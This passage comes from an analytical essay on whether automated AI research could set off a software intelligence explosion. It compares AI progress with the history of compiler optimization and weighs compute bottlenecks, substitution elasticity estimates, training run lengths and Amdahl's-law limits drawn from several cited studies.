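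That reply was right about the refactoring tools of the time, but it is out of date now that AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies. Tyler was right that the change would come one kind of task at a time, but Anthropic's figures show that gradual change can still be fast.

The size of each round's gain matters more than whether we call all this recursion. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Compilers arguably meet that definition, but meeting it implies nothing about the speed of improvement.

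### What the small gains measure

A compiler's gains from compiling itself stop after one round, but compiled code has kept getting 1% to 2% faster each year, so the claim that compiler gains leveled off is only partly true. Whether that slow rate is representative of what software research can achieve depends on the restrictions compilers work under.

The most important restriction is that a compiler has to preserve what a program computes, and it rarely replaces the program's method with a better one. People who design algorithms can change both. In the analysis of algorithms that Forethought cites, the median class became 28% more efficient each year, but only on very large inputs. The number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4, though Forethought tells readers to treat this estimate with great caution. Even so, the contrast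 with the 1% or 2% for compilers suggests that the compiler record understates the returns to research that may change the method.

Most users also expect a compiler to finish in seconds or minutes, so it can't search for long. This limit probably explains little of the record, because Minotaur searched for 39 hours without it and made SPEC's programs only 1.5% faster.

Low investment is a third possible excuse for compilers, but while it can explain why they improved slowly, it can't explain a low *r*. Compilers have attracted little money, whereas Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. But *r* compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of effort, so a field with ten researchers can have the same *r* as a field with ten thousand.

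### Better researchers, or only more of them

The weakest premise is that AI resembles compilers in the ways relevant to the argument. A faster compiler applies the same rules sooner, but a better AI system may be better at finding the next improvement.

More efficient AI also lets a company run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ.

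The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing to run as today's. Forethought warns that the first ones may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. If they needed 1,000 times as many tokens, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 20,000. That would still be several times a company's staff, and further efficiency gains would raise the number.

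A compiler can deliver only efficiency gains, since its output has to do the same job as before. Forethought distinguishes these from capability gains, which let a system do things that earlier ones couldn't. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the same abilities cheaper, while its move to GPT-4 added new ones. Capability gains could raise the quality of AI research itself.

There is some evidence that better systems do better research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have beaten human experts on an AI safety problem and, in some situations, predict more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main program. However, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours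 or days. METR guesses that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is broader evidence, but much of the support for it is confidential.

Compilers and AI do differ in a crucial way, but that doesn't show that AI progress will accelerate, because AI research also faces obstacles that mostly don't affect compiler research.

### Experiments, training runs and stubborn tasks

A compiler developer can test a new rewrite on one computer in minutes or hours, but AI researchers need large amounts of computing power to find out whether an idea works. If thinking and computing are poor substitutes for each other, millions of automated researchers would mostly wait for their experiments to finish.

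Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one can replace the other. They started from the growth model and replaced research effort with a mixture of computing power, *K*, and thinking, *L*:

```
F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))
```

γ sets the relative importance of computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily thinking can replace computing power. The table shows what happens if γ is one half and thinking rises 1,000-fold while computing power stays fixed.

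| σ | Research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, no amount of thinking can raise research effort above a ceiling. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, partly because human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves. When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is that *r* exceeds 1.

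They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The simplest version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which means computing and employees can easily replace each other.

The other version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and each became more expensive as models grew. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra thinking useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they cut the cost of an experiment and of a full training run by the same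 proportion.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are informative. The data are also sparse. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing at only one company in one year, and they assumed the same ratio of research to training computing everywhere. They acknowledge that this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

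In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who could think 1,000 times as fast, with no faster experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. He guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. By Amdahl's law, the first guess means that thinking takes about 98% of the work, and a factor near 5 means that computing takes about 80%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so both guesses can be right only if researchers can substitute one for the other, for instance by planning smaller experiments more carefully. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the two guesses fit a σ of about 0.88, or less if computers helped by less than a factor of 5. Because σ is below 1, extra thinking would still run into a ceiling, which at 0.88 is about 4,000 times the original research effort.

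There are reasons to expect that research labor can replace some computing power. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early, or concentrate on prompting and on the software around a model, which take little computing power to test. But small experiments may miss methods that work only at large scale, as the transformer's history suggests. When Forethought assumes fixed hardware, it lowers its estimate of *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, so progress could fade even under this optimistic analysis.

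Training is the next delay. Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third as long and still train a system with ten times the effective computing power.

Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and at that pace a 30-fold gain takes 22 months. Shorter runs could therefore help sustain an acceleration that had already begun, but would do little to start one. Developers can also keep improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch, although nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

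Some tasks may also resist automation, and Thorstad thinks that even one bottleneck is enough to slow growth. By Amdahl's law, though, the maximum speedup rises with the share of work automated, from 10 times at 90% to 100 times at 99%. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

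Chan and colleagues judge the evidence to be preliminary and sometimes mixed, but consistent with a path to a software-driven explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. These opinions aren't independent, because Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's earlier report, also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Several of their co-authors work at AI companies, which know the most about the subject and have a stake in it.

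### Which parts of AI progress look like compiler work

Kernels are the closest match. A matrix multiplication has to give the right answer, engineers have tuned it for years, and the chip's peak speed sets a hard limit. Leiserson's best matrix program could have run at most 2.4 times as fast with the same method. If every kernel at an AI company had that much room and agents used all of it, the company could run 2.4 times as many AI researchers, which is about 1.3 doublings. On Chan and colleagues' figures, progress becomes ten times as fast only after about 8.5 doublings. For kernels, then, the skeptical argument holds almost entirely, although agents may find the remaining gains much sooner than people would.

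Developers of the code that serves models to users face the same limits in kernels, scheduling and memory management. But they can also store a model's weights with fewer digits, or train a small model to imitate a large one. These methods change the output slightly, which a compiler may not do by default. They partly explain why the price of a given level of performance can fall 13-fold in a year while compiled code gets 2% faster. The compiler record provides little evidence about how long such gains can last.

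The compiler evidence is an even weaker guide to training methods. A new optimizer or network design has to improve the model rather than reproduce it, and some have brought large gains. Muon, for example, needs half as much computation as AdamW. The pattern of large gains on untuned software and small gains on mature software does carry over. Karpathy's agent found a 1.12x gain in code that he had already improved by hand. Learned optimizers, the closest thing to a closed loop in this area, have so far mostly matched the best hand-designed ones.

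Compilers have no counterpart to choosing what to train a model on or which new abilities to aim for. For these choices, the skeptical argument rests on general reasons for caution, such as ideas getting harder to find and experiments being slow, and compilers provide almost no further evidence. The relevant evidence has to come from AI research, and a few companies hold most of it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring those companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Economists could then use those numbers to estimate *r* directly instead of relying on Whitfill and Wu's single ratio.
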